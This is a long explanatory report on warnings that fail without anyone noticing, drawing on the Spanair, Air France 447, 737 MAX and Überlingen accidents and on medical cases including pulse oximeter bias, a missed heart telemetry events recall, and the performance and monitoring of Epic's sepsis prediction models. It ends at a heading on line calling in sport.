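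Four nurse scientists then used all the recorded signals to judge 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythm disturbances, and found 88.8 percent of them false. That figure doesn't apply to all 2.5 million alarms. Even true alarms often called for no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93 percent were for episodes too short to need treatment, leaving about a dozen that did. The nurses judged only alarms, so these figures don't show how often the monitors missed a real disturbance.

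Drew and colleagues attribute excessive alarms to a combination of unsuitable settings, patients' conditions and weak algorithms. They also warn that staff who find the noise unbearable may silence alarms without checking the patient or disable them permanently. Too many false alarms can therefore lead staff to turn an alarm off, and a colleague on the next shift may not know it is off.

Evidence that cutting the number of alarms relieves fatigue is limited. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that most people in the field accept that more alarms mean more fatigue, but that researchers have not established how strong the link is and do not agree on how to measure fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German university hospital in early 2024, found no significant difference in fatigue between those who worked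 more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. Exposure may still be harmful, because the comparison was small and the nurses who suffer most may cut their hours or leave.

Removing useless alarms is still worthwhile, because each one takes somebody's time. But a higher threshold or a longer delay can stop false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, and staff who hear fewer false alarms may also come to rely more on its silence. A hospital that counts only the alarms it removed would not notice if its monitors had become less sensitive while its staff relied on them more.

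### When the human reserve weakens too

An organisation may accept an imperfect alarm because a skilled person is also watching for the same problem. This backup works only if the person watches as carefully with the alarm as without it, and keeps the skill to do so.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, call apparent over-reliance a recognised source of bad outcomes with decision aids. In a 2004 study of breast screening, Alberdi and other colleagues gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer, along with the marks of a program that points out suspicious areas. The sets included an unusually large share of cancers that the program had failed to mark correctly. Another 19 readers saw the same mammograms without the program's marks. The readers with the program found fewer of the cancers, and the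 difference was largest for those it had failed to mark correctly. They seem to have treated the lack of a mark as evidence that a breast was healthy. Because the researchers deliberately included so many of the program's failures, the result can't show whether such programs do harm overall, but it does suggest that when an aid misses something, its users can become more likely to miss it too.

Evidence on the second condition comes from colonoscopy, where a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and an AI program can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced such programs with the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from about 28 percent to about 22 percent.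 The researchers took this as a sign that regular use of AI had weakened the doctors' own ability to find growths.

The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI over the same months. A fall of that size is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the patients may have differed between the two periods, and critics said a heavier workload after AI was introduced could also have caused it. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the program's marks and searched less actively, which might be easier to reverse. A better study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, then test all of them without it.

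The Polish doctors knew that the program was off during these examinations, so they had good reason to search carefully. A doctor whose program had failed silently would not know that extra care was needed. Any loss of skill would then add to the misplaced reliance that the mammogram readers showed, and the patient could be worse off than if the clinic had never bought the program.

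## How have cockpit and air traffic warnings failed without telling anyone?

Regulators long regarded an airliner's take-off warning as a backup for its pilots, who use checklists to prepare the aircraft. On 20 August 2008, the pilots of Spanair flight 5022, a McDonnell Douglas MD-82, took off from Madrid with the flaps and slats retracted, and the warning did not sound. Flaps and slats are movable surfaces on the wings that give extra lift at low speed. Without them, the aircraft stalled seconds after leaving the ground, and 154 of the 172 people on board died.

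The pilots had several chances to notice the mistake. According to *Report A-032/2008* by Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, the captain interrupted one checklist just before its last item, the flaps and slats. *Lift Deficit* (Lacagnina, 2012) reports that the first officer later called out a flap setting of 11 degrees, probably because he saw what he was used to seeing. The take-off warning is meant to catch such mistakes, but the cockpit voice recorder picked up no sound from it during the take-off run.

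### How the take-off warning could go quiet

The MD-82's take-off warning sounds a horn and a synthetic voice if the pilots push both throttles forward on the ground while the flaps, the slats or certain other controls are in the wrong position. It has to stay off in the air because aircraft normally cruise with their flaps retracted. On the ground, the aircraft's weight compresses the nose landing gear leg and closes switches that send current to a group of relays (switches worked by an electromagnet). One of these relays, R2-5, connects the take-off warning. After take-off the leg extends, the current stops, and a spring returns the relay to its resting position, which disconnects the warning.

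A relay that loses its current on the ground disconnects the warning. With the reverse arrangement, though, a loose wire in flight could have set off the horn whenever the throttles were forward.

The cockpit had a light for faults in the central unit that generates audible warnings, but the light would not come on if a working unit received an "in flight" signal on the ground. During the investigation, a team cut the power to R2-5 on a similar aircraft in Washington, left the flaps and slats wrongly set and advanced the throttles. No warning sounded, and the only abnormal reading, according to CIAIAC, was a high temperature from a probe on the fuselage.

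The MD-82's manufacturer did not have to duplicate the parts of the take-off warning or fit a light to show that it had failed. The MD-80 series, which includes the MD-82, was certified under rules that predated March 1978, when the United States made take-off warnings compulsory. Even then, regulators classed the warnings as non-essential and required neither safeguard. Yet airlines were not allowed to dispatch an MD-80 with the warning out of order. CIAIAC called this inconsistent, because a crew might have no way of knowing that the aircraft should stay on the ground.

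### What the hot probe revealed

The probe measures the outside air temperature, and a heater keeps ice off it in flight. R2-5 also controls this heater, which should be off on the ground. When the Spanair crew first taxied out, about an hour before the accident, they saw the reading climb abnormally to 104°C and turned back.

Technicians confirmed that the heater was on. The airline's rules allowed a flight without the heater if no icing was forecast, so the technicians pulled its circuit breaker and released the aircraft. Pulling the breaker had no effect on the take-off warning, but it removed the only visible sign of a possible relay fault. Neither the pilots nor the technicians knew that the heater problem could indicate such a fault. The maintenance manual had instructions for a heater that stayed cold in flight but none for one that came on at the gate.

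The flight recorder showed five earlier episodes of overheating in the previous two days, and the crews had noticed two of them. Spanair required crews to test the take-off warning only before the first flight of the day, and none of the episodes happened then. If the same intermittent fault affected both the probe and the warning, the daily test missed it each time.

Records from other aircraft make this suspicion reasonable. Between 2000 and 2008, Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, received 103 reports of odd probe temperatures on the ground, and a new R2-5 relay fixed 71 of them. Boeing also knew of 13 cases in which the take-off warning failed its preflight test and a new relay fixed it. In July 2009, another Spanair crew saw the probe reach 99°C while they were taxiing in Palma de Mallorca. They remembered the accident and tested the take-off warning, which failed. After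 checking the flaps and slats themselves, they flew to Barcelona, where technicians found the warning working but replaced R2-5 anyway, and the overheating stopped.

Laboratory examinations of the relay from the wreckage between 2009 and 2011 did not establish why the take-off warning failed. They showed that two contacts in the heater's section had at some point fused together and separated again, which explains the hot probe. But when the examiners clamped one pair of contacts together, the relay's other sections, including the one for the take-off warning, still worked. A dead electromagnet or a loss of power would have affected both the heater and the warning, but the electromagnet still worked. Other equipment that drew its current through R2-5 had also worked normally on the ground, including the left engine, which had idled at its ground speed.

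The investigators also ruled out a loss of power to the warning unit. On the cockpit recording, the synthetic voice calling "stall" has an echo because two modules were driving two speakers slightly out of step, and one of those modules shared its power supply with the take-off warning. That left a broken wire or a faulty throttle switch, which they could not check because the crash and fire had destroyed the parts. CIAIAC concluded that it could not reliably establish why the warning did not sound. Many retellings blame the relay, which may well have been at fault, but the only defect anyone found in it does not explain why the warning failed.

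### The argument over testing

On 16 August 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-82 took off from Detroit with its flaps and slats retracted and crashed, killing more than 150 people. Its take-off warning had no electrical power. American investigators traced the power loss to a circuit breaker but could not determine whether it had malfunctioned or the crew had opened it.

The following month McDonnell Douglas sent all operators of the type a telex recommending that they test the warning before every flight. American airlines adopted the practice, but the recommendation had less effect elsewhere. The manufacturer's manual called for a test before the first flight of the day and on "through flights", a term it did not define until 2009. Spanair tested once a day. Of five other European airlines that CIAIAC looked at, three tested before every flight.

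After the Madrid accident, the European Aviation Safety Agency made the test compulsory before every flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an alert a week later that only recommended reviewing procedures, and CIAIAC asked it to go further. Testing before every flight seems well justified because it takes little time, but it can't find a fault that develops between the gate and the runway, and it can miss an intermittent one. CIAIAC therefore also recommended new design rules requiring either that no single failure could disable the warning or that the crew would get a clear signal when it failed.

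Someone also has to carry out the test. On 5 June 2007 an MD-83 of the airline MAP took off from Lanzarote with 140 passengers and its flaps and slats retracted, and the take-off warning did not sound. *Report IN-022/2007* (2009), the Spanish investigation, traces the failure to a maintenance check in Madrid the night before. To test the wingtip strobe lights, which flash only in flight, technicians had opened the circuit breaker that feeds R2-5 and neighbouring relays. They left it open, without the safety tag the maintenance manual required. From then on, many of the aircraft's systems operated as if it were in flight.

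The crew's checklist included a test of the take-off warning, and the open breaker would have made the test fail. They skipped it before both flights that day. The first flight, to Lanzarote, arrived without further trouble. On the second, the aircraft rolled 63 degrees to the right and 60 degrees to the left after take-off, and steadied only when its speed passed 200 knots. It returned to Lanzarote with nobody hurt.

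This failure was less silent than the one in Madrid, but a pilot had to know the wiring to interpret the signs. The open breaker had cut power to a group of relays, so several fault indications came on in the cockpit before each take-off, including one for the stall warning. The co-pilot tried to reset them, and neither pilot looked for a common cause. Another crew had turned back the day before after similar indications in the same aircraft, and technicians had then found the same breaker open.

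### Air France 447 and the 60-knot limit

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilot who took over raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. It stayed stalled until it hit the water, a little over four minutes after the speed readings failed.

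A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too steep. Normally the A330's flight computers prevent this, whatever the pilot does. When the speed readings became inconsistent, the computers switched to a mode without that protection, leaving only a stall warning: a voice calling "stall, stall", a cricket sound and a general warning light. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French investigation authority, explains that the warning used the highest valid angle of attack from the aircraft's sensors. If all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots, the computers treated the angles as invalid, and the warning could not sound.

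This rule was meant to prevent false warnings, because the sensors need a strong flow of air to measure the angle properly. An airliner in normal flight is never slower than 60 knots. But this one was falling with its nose up, so the air came steeply from below and the forward-facing speed probes read far too low. The real airflow was much faster than 60 knots, and the discarded angle readings were probably good enough to show a deep stall.

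AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds without the pilots mentioning it. The warning stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, around the time the captain returned from his rest. When the pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the measured speed rose above the limit for valid readings and the warning came back. A pilot judging by the alarm would have concluded that pulling up helped and pushing down made things worse.

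Nobody knows how far this misled the crew, who had not responded while the warning was working. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they either believed the warning was false or mistook the shaking of the stalled aircraft for a sign of flying too fast. BEA found that other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had also tended to dismiss the warning. At high altitude, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the warning threshold, so turbulence can set off a brief warning that needs no urgent response. Pilots almost never heard the warning in training, and their displays showed neither a symbol repeating it nor the angle of attack.

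BEA also criticised the flight director, a pair of bars that show the pilot where to steer, for disappearing when its data became inconsistent and reappearing on its own when conditions allowed. BEA thought this could make the bars more credible, since a pilot would assume that they appeared only when they were right. A stall warning that stops on its own may similarly lead a pilot to assume that the plane is no longer stalled. The magazine Flying reported that the investigators recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

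### The alert that most 737 MAX aircraft never had

Angle-of-attack sensors also played a part in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. The aircraft has one sensor on each side of its nose. If their readings differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, the pilots' displays should have shown the message "AOA DISAGREE".

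Boeing had intended this alert as standard equipment, but the display software linked it to an optional angle-of-attack gauge that most airlines had not bought. As a result, the message could not appear on about four in five of the aircraft, including both that crashed. Nothing had broken, so an inspection for wear or damage would not have found the fault. The only sign of it was that the message did not appear in situations that rarely occurred.

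Boeing's engineers discovered the error in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. The company decided the alert was not necessary for safety and planned to correct the software in an update due in 2020. It told the FAA and the airlines only after the first crash. In May 2019 Boeing said its senior leaders had also not known until after that crash. Even if the alert was unnecessary, airlines had a right to know it was missing, because they might otherwise treat the lack of a message as evidence that the sensors agreed.

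In both crashes, a single sensor gave a false reading, and an automatic system called MCAS, which relied on that sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The missing alert did not cause the crashes. It had no connection to MCAS and would not have stopped it. The pilots were already dealing with a violently shaking control column and disagreeing speed and altitude readings, and one more message might not have helped them.

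The alert might have mattered more on the ground. A different crew had flown the aircraft that crashed in Indonesia the evening before, with the same faulty sensor, and landed safely. They reported problems with speed and altitude but had no disagreement message to report, and technicians did not identify the faulty sensor. For this reason, Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert as a contributing factor. In Ethiopia the sensor failed just after take-off, so an alert could not have prompted a repair.

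### The controller at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled that airspace from Zurich, and its technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode while they worked on it. The controller could still see the aircraft on screen but had not been told that the system could no longer visually mark pairs of aircraft on course to come too close.

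The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and a delayed flight into another airport was taking up much of his attention. He noticed the conflict less than a minute before the collision and told the passenger jet to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance equipment on board the two aircraft instructed the passenger jet to climb and the cargo aircraft to descend. The passenger jet's crew followed the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended.

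A sound alert in the control room still worked, but it went off only about half a minute before the collision, too late to be much use, and nobody there noticed it. In Karlsruhe, a German controller's system showed the conflict about two minutes before the collision, which suggests how much time the missing alert might have given Zurich. He repeatedly tried to phone Zurich, but the main line there was out of service because of the maintenance work, and the backup line had a fault.

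The same maintenance work had disabled both the Zurich controller's alert and the main telephone line on which an outsider could have warned him instead, so he never received the calls made to him. During the 2003 blackout, the neighbouring company's calls at least got through.

### Four kinds of silence

In all four cases, some information about the problem existed elsewhere. In Madrid, it may have been the temperature reading, which nobody linked to the warning. On Air France 447, the computers had marked the angle readings as invalid but did not show this to the pilots. Boeing's engineers knew their alert was missing, and Skyguide's technicians knew the radar was in a reduced mode.

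The causes were quite different, and so was the chance that a test would have exposed them.

| Warning | Why it was silent | Would a test before use have exposed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off warning, Madrid | Unproven, but one failed relay, wire or switch would be enough | Yes, if the fault was already present |
| Stall warning, Air France 447 | The computers discarded angle readings at very low measured speeds | Only if the test simulated a stall at such speeds |
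| Sensor disagreement alert, 737 MAX | The software disabled it on aircraft without an optional gauge | Yes, if the test simulated two disagreeing sensors |
| Visual conflict alert, Zurich | Maintenance had made it unavailable | Yes, but the technicians could simply have told the controller |

More frequent testing would have helped Air France 447 the least, because every part of its stall warning worked as designed. The pilots needed a way to tell "no stall" from "no valid reading". Satellite navigation equipment already provides this by flagging unreliable positions. A "stall warning unavailable" message would have removed the false reassurance, but the crew had ignored the warning for 54 seconds and might have ignored the message too.

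## How do medical monitors miss patients while appearing to work?

Some medical monitors have shown believable but wrong readings, others have detected a problem without alerting anyone, and some prediction programs have missed most of the patients they were meant to identify. Hospitals have less reason to look for a failed warning than air crash investigators do, because sick patients can get worse even when every monitor works, and staff may attribute a patient's decline to the illness rather than to a missed alarm.

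### A believable number

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates what percentage of the haemoglobin in the arteries is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than haemoglobin without it, so the device estimates the oxygen level by comparing how much of each is absorbed.

Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, but by a nearly constant amount, while the blood in the arteries pulses with each heartbeat. The device therefore divides the pulsing part of each signal by the steady part and compares the results:

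R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

A higher R means less oxygen. The device converts R to a percentage using a calibration curve, which the manufacturer makes by giving healthy volunteers air with less and less oxygen and testing their blood.

Skin pigment can make the reading too high. The red lamp emits a narrow range of wavelengths, and melanin, the main skin pigment, absorbs the shorter ones more strongly, so the light that reaches the blood differs slightly from the light the calibration assumed. If melanin blocked half the light at every wavelength, the pulsing and steady parts would both halve and R would stay the same. Dark skin also leaves less light for the detector to measure. And if most of the volunteers had light skin, the calibration curve fits light skin best.

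*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. Most doctors would find an oximeter reading of 92 to 96 percent acceptable. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the blood sample showed an oxygen saturation below 88 percent for 11.7 percent of such readings from Black patients and 3.6 percent of those from White patients. In intensive care units at 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 percent.

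The study used the race in patients' records rather than measuring their skin color, and it could include only patients whose doctors had ordered a blood sample. A later laboratory study by Gudelunas and colleagues, *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry in Darkly Pigmented Skin* (2024), suggests that pigment is only part of the explanation. Among healthy volunteers, oximeters were most likely to miss low oxygen in those with both dark skin and weak blood flow in the finger. Weak blood flow is common in very sick patients, so a device could pass a test on healthy people with warm hands and still do badly in intensive care.

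A small bias can cause many misses near an alarm's threshold. In an invented example, a patient's true level is 87 percent, the alarm sounds below 90, and readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 2 points. Without bias, about 7 percent of readings would be 90 or higher and fail to trigger the alarm. If the device read 2 points too high on average, about 31 percent would fail to trigger it, and nothing on the screen would look wrong.

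In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on testing oximeters before sale. In its announcement, the FDA said the evidence suggests "some accuracy differences" between people with lighter and darker skin. According to Al-Faruque (2025), in *Pulse Oximeters*, the FDA's draft asks manufacturers for data that better represent the patients who will use the device, and for labels that clearly state its limits. Under the FDA's 2013 guidance, a test needed only two volunteers with dark skin, or 15 percent of the group if that was more. Van Alstin, in *FDA issues proposed guidance for improving reliability of pulse oximeters*, expected a final version in 2025, but in April 2026 the FDA's website still marked *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) as a draft and "not for implementation".

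Even a final version would mainly affect devices that manufacturers submit for review after it appears, and hospitals will keep using the ones they already have. The FDA advises people who use an oximeter at home not to rely on it alone and to watch their symptoms.

### Heart rhythms nobody reviewed

A pulse oximeter's error starts at the sensor. In a heart monitoring service run by a Philips subsidiary, the sensors worked, but some of their recordings never reached a person.

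Patients in the service wear a monitor at home that records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Software analyses the recordings and sends suspicious ones to a cardiology technician, who decides whether to notify the patient's doctor. From July 2022 to July 2024, the software failed to send some of these events to the technicians. FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* explains that the missed events included episodes an algorithm had already identified as abnormal, such as ventricular tachycardia and pauses in the heartbeat. Some of the missed events met the criteria for notifying the patient's doctor, but the doctors were not notified.

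The fault was a disabled step called "Secondary Analysis", according to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024). The service had 41,282 customers and ran on a single copy of the software, so one wrong setting could affect patients across the United States. The recall covers software versions 6.5 to 7.4, which suggests that the fault persisted through several updates.

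Only some events were lost, so technicians still had recordings to review and doctors still received reports. Neither group had an obvious reason to suspect that anything was missing. Comparing the number of events the software received with the number reviewed or deliberately rejected might have exposed the gap. Sending a recording of a known dangerous rhythm through the whole service, to see whether a doctor got a call, might also have exposed it.

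The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and 2 reported deaths related to the fault. These reports don't prove that a timely call would have prevented the harm. The true number could be higher, because doctors who didn't know about the missing events had no reason to report harm from them.

The FDA's recall record lists the cause as "use error", which the agency can revise until the recall ends. Philips (2025) called the fault a "software configuration issue" that it had "proactively identified", although by then the fault had lasted about two years. In December 2024 Philips wrote to customers offering to reprocess the old recordings. Doctors had to log in to a website and choose which patients to include. Any urgent event found in the new analysis would appear in a summary report on the website, without the usual urgent notification to the doctor.

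### Glucose alerts and the phone

Many people with diabetes wear a glucose sensor that sends readings to a smartphone app, which should sound an alert if the level becomes dangerous. In February 2025 the FDA warned that some users had not received or heard these alerts. AHA (2025), the American Hospital Association's news service, reported that this had happened to people who thought they had set them up, and that some cases may have contributed to serious harm, including deaths.

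Here the failure came at the last step before the user. The phone can suppress the sound even when the sensor and app work correctly. According to FDA (2025), a user may turn on "do not disturb" and forget about it, or the phone may put an app to sleep after a period without use. Connecting wireless earphones or a car's audio system can change the alert volume or block the alert. An operating system update can change the settings, or the app may not support the new version.

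The manufacturer of a glucose sensor cannot control the software on a customer's phone the way a hospital can on its own monitors. The FDA therefore advises users to turn off automatic system updates until they have confirmed that the app supports the new version. This protects the alerts but can delay security fixes, which is a drawback for a phone that may also control an insulin pump.

The FDA also recommends checking the alert settings at least once a month and after any update or new accessory. If a changed setting silences alerts, monthly checks would leave them off for about two weeks on average. The settings page can look correct while the sound goes to earphones that nobody is wearing, so listening for an actual alert is a better check.

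### Epic's first sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Early treatment improves survival, but the first signs are easy to confuse with other illnesses. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a program that calculates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes from data such as vital signs and laboratory results. If the score passes a threshold set by the hospital, the program alerts staff.

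In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model gave no alert for 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, so its sensitivity was 33 percent. Yet it gave alerts in 18 percent of all stays, and only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

The researchers also measured the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* reported that the model scored 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own material. Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes, and in Michigan Medicine's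 *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers described these as too imprecise to matter to patients or hospitals.

This test does not show whether the model got worse over time or never worked well in Michigan. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that a later study of the model in several hospitals found weaker results where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. Either way, a hospital that buys such a program is relying on a sensitivity that the program doesn't have.

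Models can also become less accurate with age. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and ways of recording data change.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a different statistical method and that hospitals can train on their own patients. It was also meant to fix problems such as the first version's use of antibiotics as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert triggered by the order comes too late to help much.

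Three studies tested the new version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested it at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, recording its scores without showing them to staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, did the same at the nearby Tufts hospitals, but without training the model on local patients.

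| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, Michigan, 2021 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Second version, Wong and colleagues | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed by the researchers) | 13–26% |
| Second version, Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Second version, Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the tests used different thresholds and the 2021 test used a different definition of sepsis. But Wong and colleagues also ran both versions on the same patients, and the new one did better at all four sites. It is a clear improvement, but it still misses many patients at thresholds hospitals might choose.

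Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in Michigan but 37 at Emory in Georgia to reach 60 percent sensitivity at both. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40 percent of cases without any visible sign that the setting was wrong.

The 60 percent figure also leaves out some patients. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis during that hour without one. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Counting them as misses lowers sensitivity to between 42 and 54 percent. No program could have given much warning of sepsis that was present on arrival, but nurses should know that the absence of an alert in the first hour is almost no evidence that a patient doesn't have sepsis.

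Other patients are missing from the studies. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis counts only patients for whom staff ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the doctors and the model both missed a case, the patient was recorded as not having sepsis, and the model's failure to alert counted as correct. The security team that compiled its list of break-ins from its own alarm log made a similar mistake, but the sepsis list comes from the doctors, so it can at least reveal cases that only the model missed.

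The results also depend on which definition of sepsis researchers choose. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 visits. One produced 5,832 cases and another 2,366, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. They found no decline in performance, but the study lasted less than six months.

How much the model adds to a doctor's own judgement is less certain. A doctor's order for a lactate test is often a sign that they suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first such order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they judged the model against the earliest order for lactate, cultures or antibiotics.

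Like the dead gas detector, the sepsis model at Tufts was usually right when it gave no alarm, even where it missed most cases. It flagged only 35 percent of sepsis cases in patients under 34, against 67 percent in those over 69. But because sepsis is much rarer in the young, 99.5 percent of the unflagged younger patients did not have it, compared with 96.5 percent of the unflagged older ones. The 35 percent is imprecise because the younger group had only 54 cases. Still, a hospital that looked only at how many unflagged patients were free of sepsis would think the model worked better for younger patients, even though it missed a larger share of their cases.

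Tuttle and colleagues also object to the usual way of calculating the AUROC. Researchers typically take each sepsis patient's highest score before the illness began and compare it with other patients' highest scores. Staff on the ward can't do this, because they don't know when sepsis will start. When Tuttle's team judged the scores hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with a similar time window and a locally trained model, so the drop at Tufts may partly reflect the lack of local training.

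Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after one goes off, to reduce alarm fatigue. With an eight-hour mute, the AUROC at Tufts fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. An early false alert could mute a later one that mattered. This result comes from a simulation at one health system, but it suggests a hospital should test the model with its muting rules on, since staff will get only the alerts that aren't muted.

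### How successful treatment makes an alarm look worse

Once staff act on a model's alerts, its record becomes harder to interpret. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will go into septic shock unless someone intervenes. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. The table shows how the model would appear to perform if staff treated everyone it flagged.

| Effect of treatment | Shock after an alert | Shock with no alert | Apparent sensitivity | Alerts that look correct |
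|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 80% | 40% |
| Prevents half of cases | 40 | 20 | 67% | 20% |
| Prevents nine in ten | 8 | 20 | 29% | 4% |

In the last row, the alarm has saved 72 people from shock, yet it looks worse than Epic's first model did in Michigan. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe such a model as a victim of its own success. A hospital that judged the alarm by these figures alone might switch it off.

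The effect can also hide a real decline. If sensitivity appears to fall from 80 to 67 percent, the model may have weakened or the treatment may have improved. In the example, the number of patients who go into shock with no alert helps distinguish between these explanations. It stays at 20 however good the treatment is, but rises if the model misses more cases. In the preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show mathematically that treatment doesn't affect the share of correct silences as long as the model influences care only through its alerts. A real hospital would still have to check whether its patients had become sicker, or whether staff were watching the unflagged ones less closely.

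Acting on alerts can also make a model look better than it is. An alert for sepsis may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders count toward the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though they found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model went live.

Balcarcel and colleagues give a more worrying hypothetical example. A model predicts a 9 percent chance of survival for a certain type of patient, and the hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance, so these patients don't get one and die. When the developers retrain the model on the new data, it predicts a survival chance of zero. Its forecasts appear to be getting more accurate, and nobody finds out whether the treatment would have worked.

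A hospital could avoid these distortions by hiding the alerts for a random group of patients and comparing the model's predictions with what happens to them. But once staff rely on a model, withholding its alerts may put patients at risk. Running the model before launch without showing staff its alerts avoids that problem, but doesn't measure how well the model performs three years later.

Ansari and colleagues propose to estimate statistically how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and add them back. In their simulations, this recovered the model's true sensitivity. The method requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works. It also assumes researchers have accounted for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, an assumption they can't test. Because it handles only one prediction per patient, it would need further work to assess a sepsis model that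 gives a new score every 15 minutes.

### What regulators ask and what hospitals check

Regulators have started to ask what happens to medical AI after approval, but much of what they have published is draft or optional. In draft guidance on AI in medical devices from January 2025, the FDA warned that performance may decline in use and advised that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". The FDA has put a final version on its "B-list" of guidance it intends to publish if resources allow.

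In August 2025, the FDA finalised guidance for manufacturers that want advance approval for later changes to their AI. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), their plans should describe how they will monitor performance in use, how often, what would trigger action and how they would return to an earlier version. Manufacturers should also check for declines in particular groups of patients, which an overall average could hide. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that these recommendations are not binding.

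In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that developers mostly test these devices on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how the devices will behave as conditions change. It asked what tools hospitals and companies use for monitoring, what prompts them to investigate, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. The FDA stressed that the request was not guidance and did not propose new policy. Its questions were basic, which suggests that it did not yet have a standard method to recommend.

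International regulators are working on the same problem. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) has separate chapters on monitoring and on performance in real use.

Much of the checking falls to hospitals. In *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues analysed a national survey and found that 61 percent of hospitals using predictive models had tested them for accuracy on local data, but only 44 percent had tested them for bias. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a single test before launch could count as a yes, so the share that keeps checking may be much lower.

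Hospitals do not always replace a model after evidence of a problem is published. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan test, Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of its sepsis model.

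## What does silence mean in line calling and drug testing in sport?

Sports officials often treat an alarm's silence as a ruling. If a line-calling system makes no call, the ball counts as in, and if a laboratory finds nothing in a sample, the athlete keeps competing. A television replay can expose a missed call in tennis or football within seconds, but an athlete whose drug use was missed may go undetected for years.

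### Three missed calls on Centre Court

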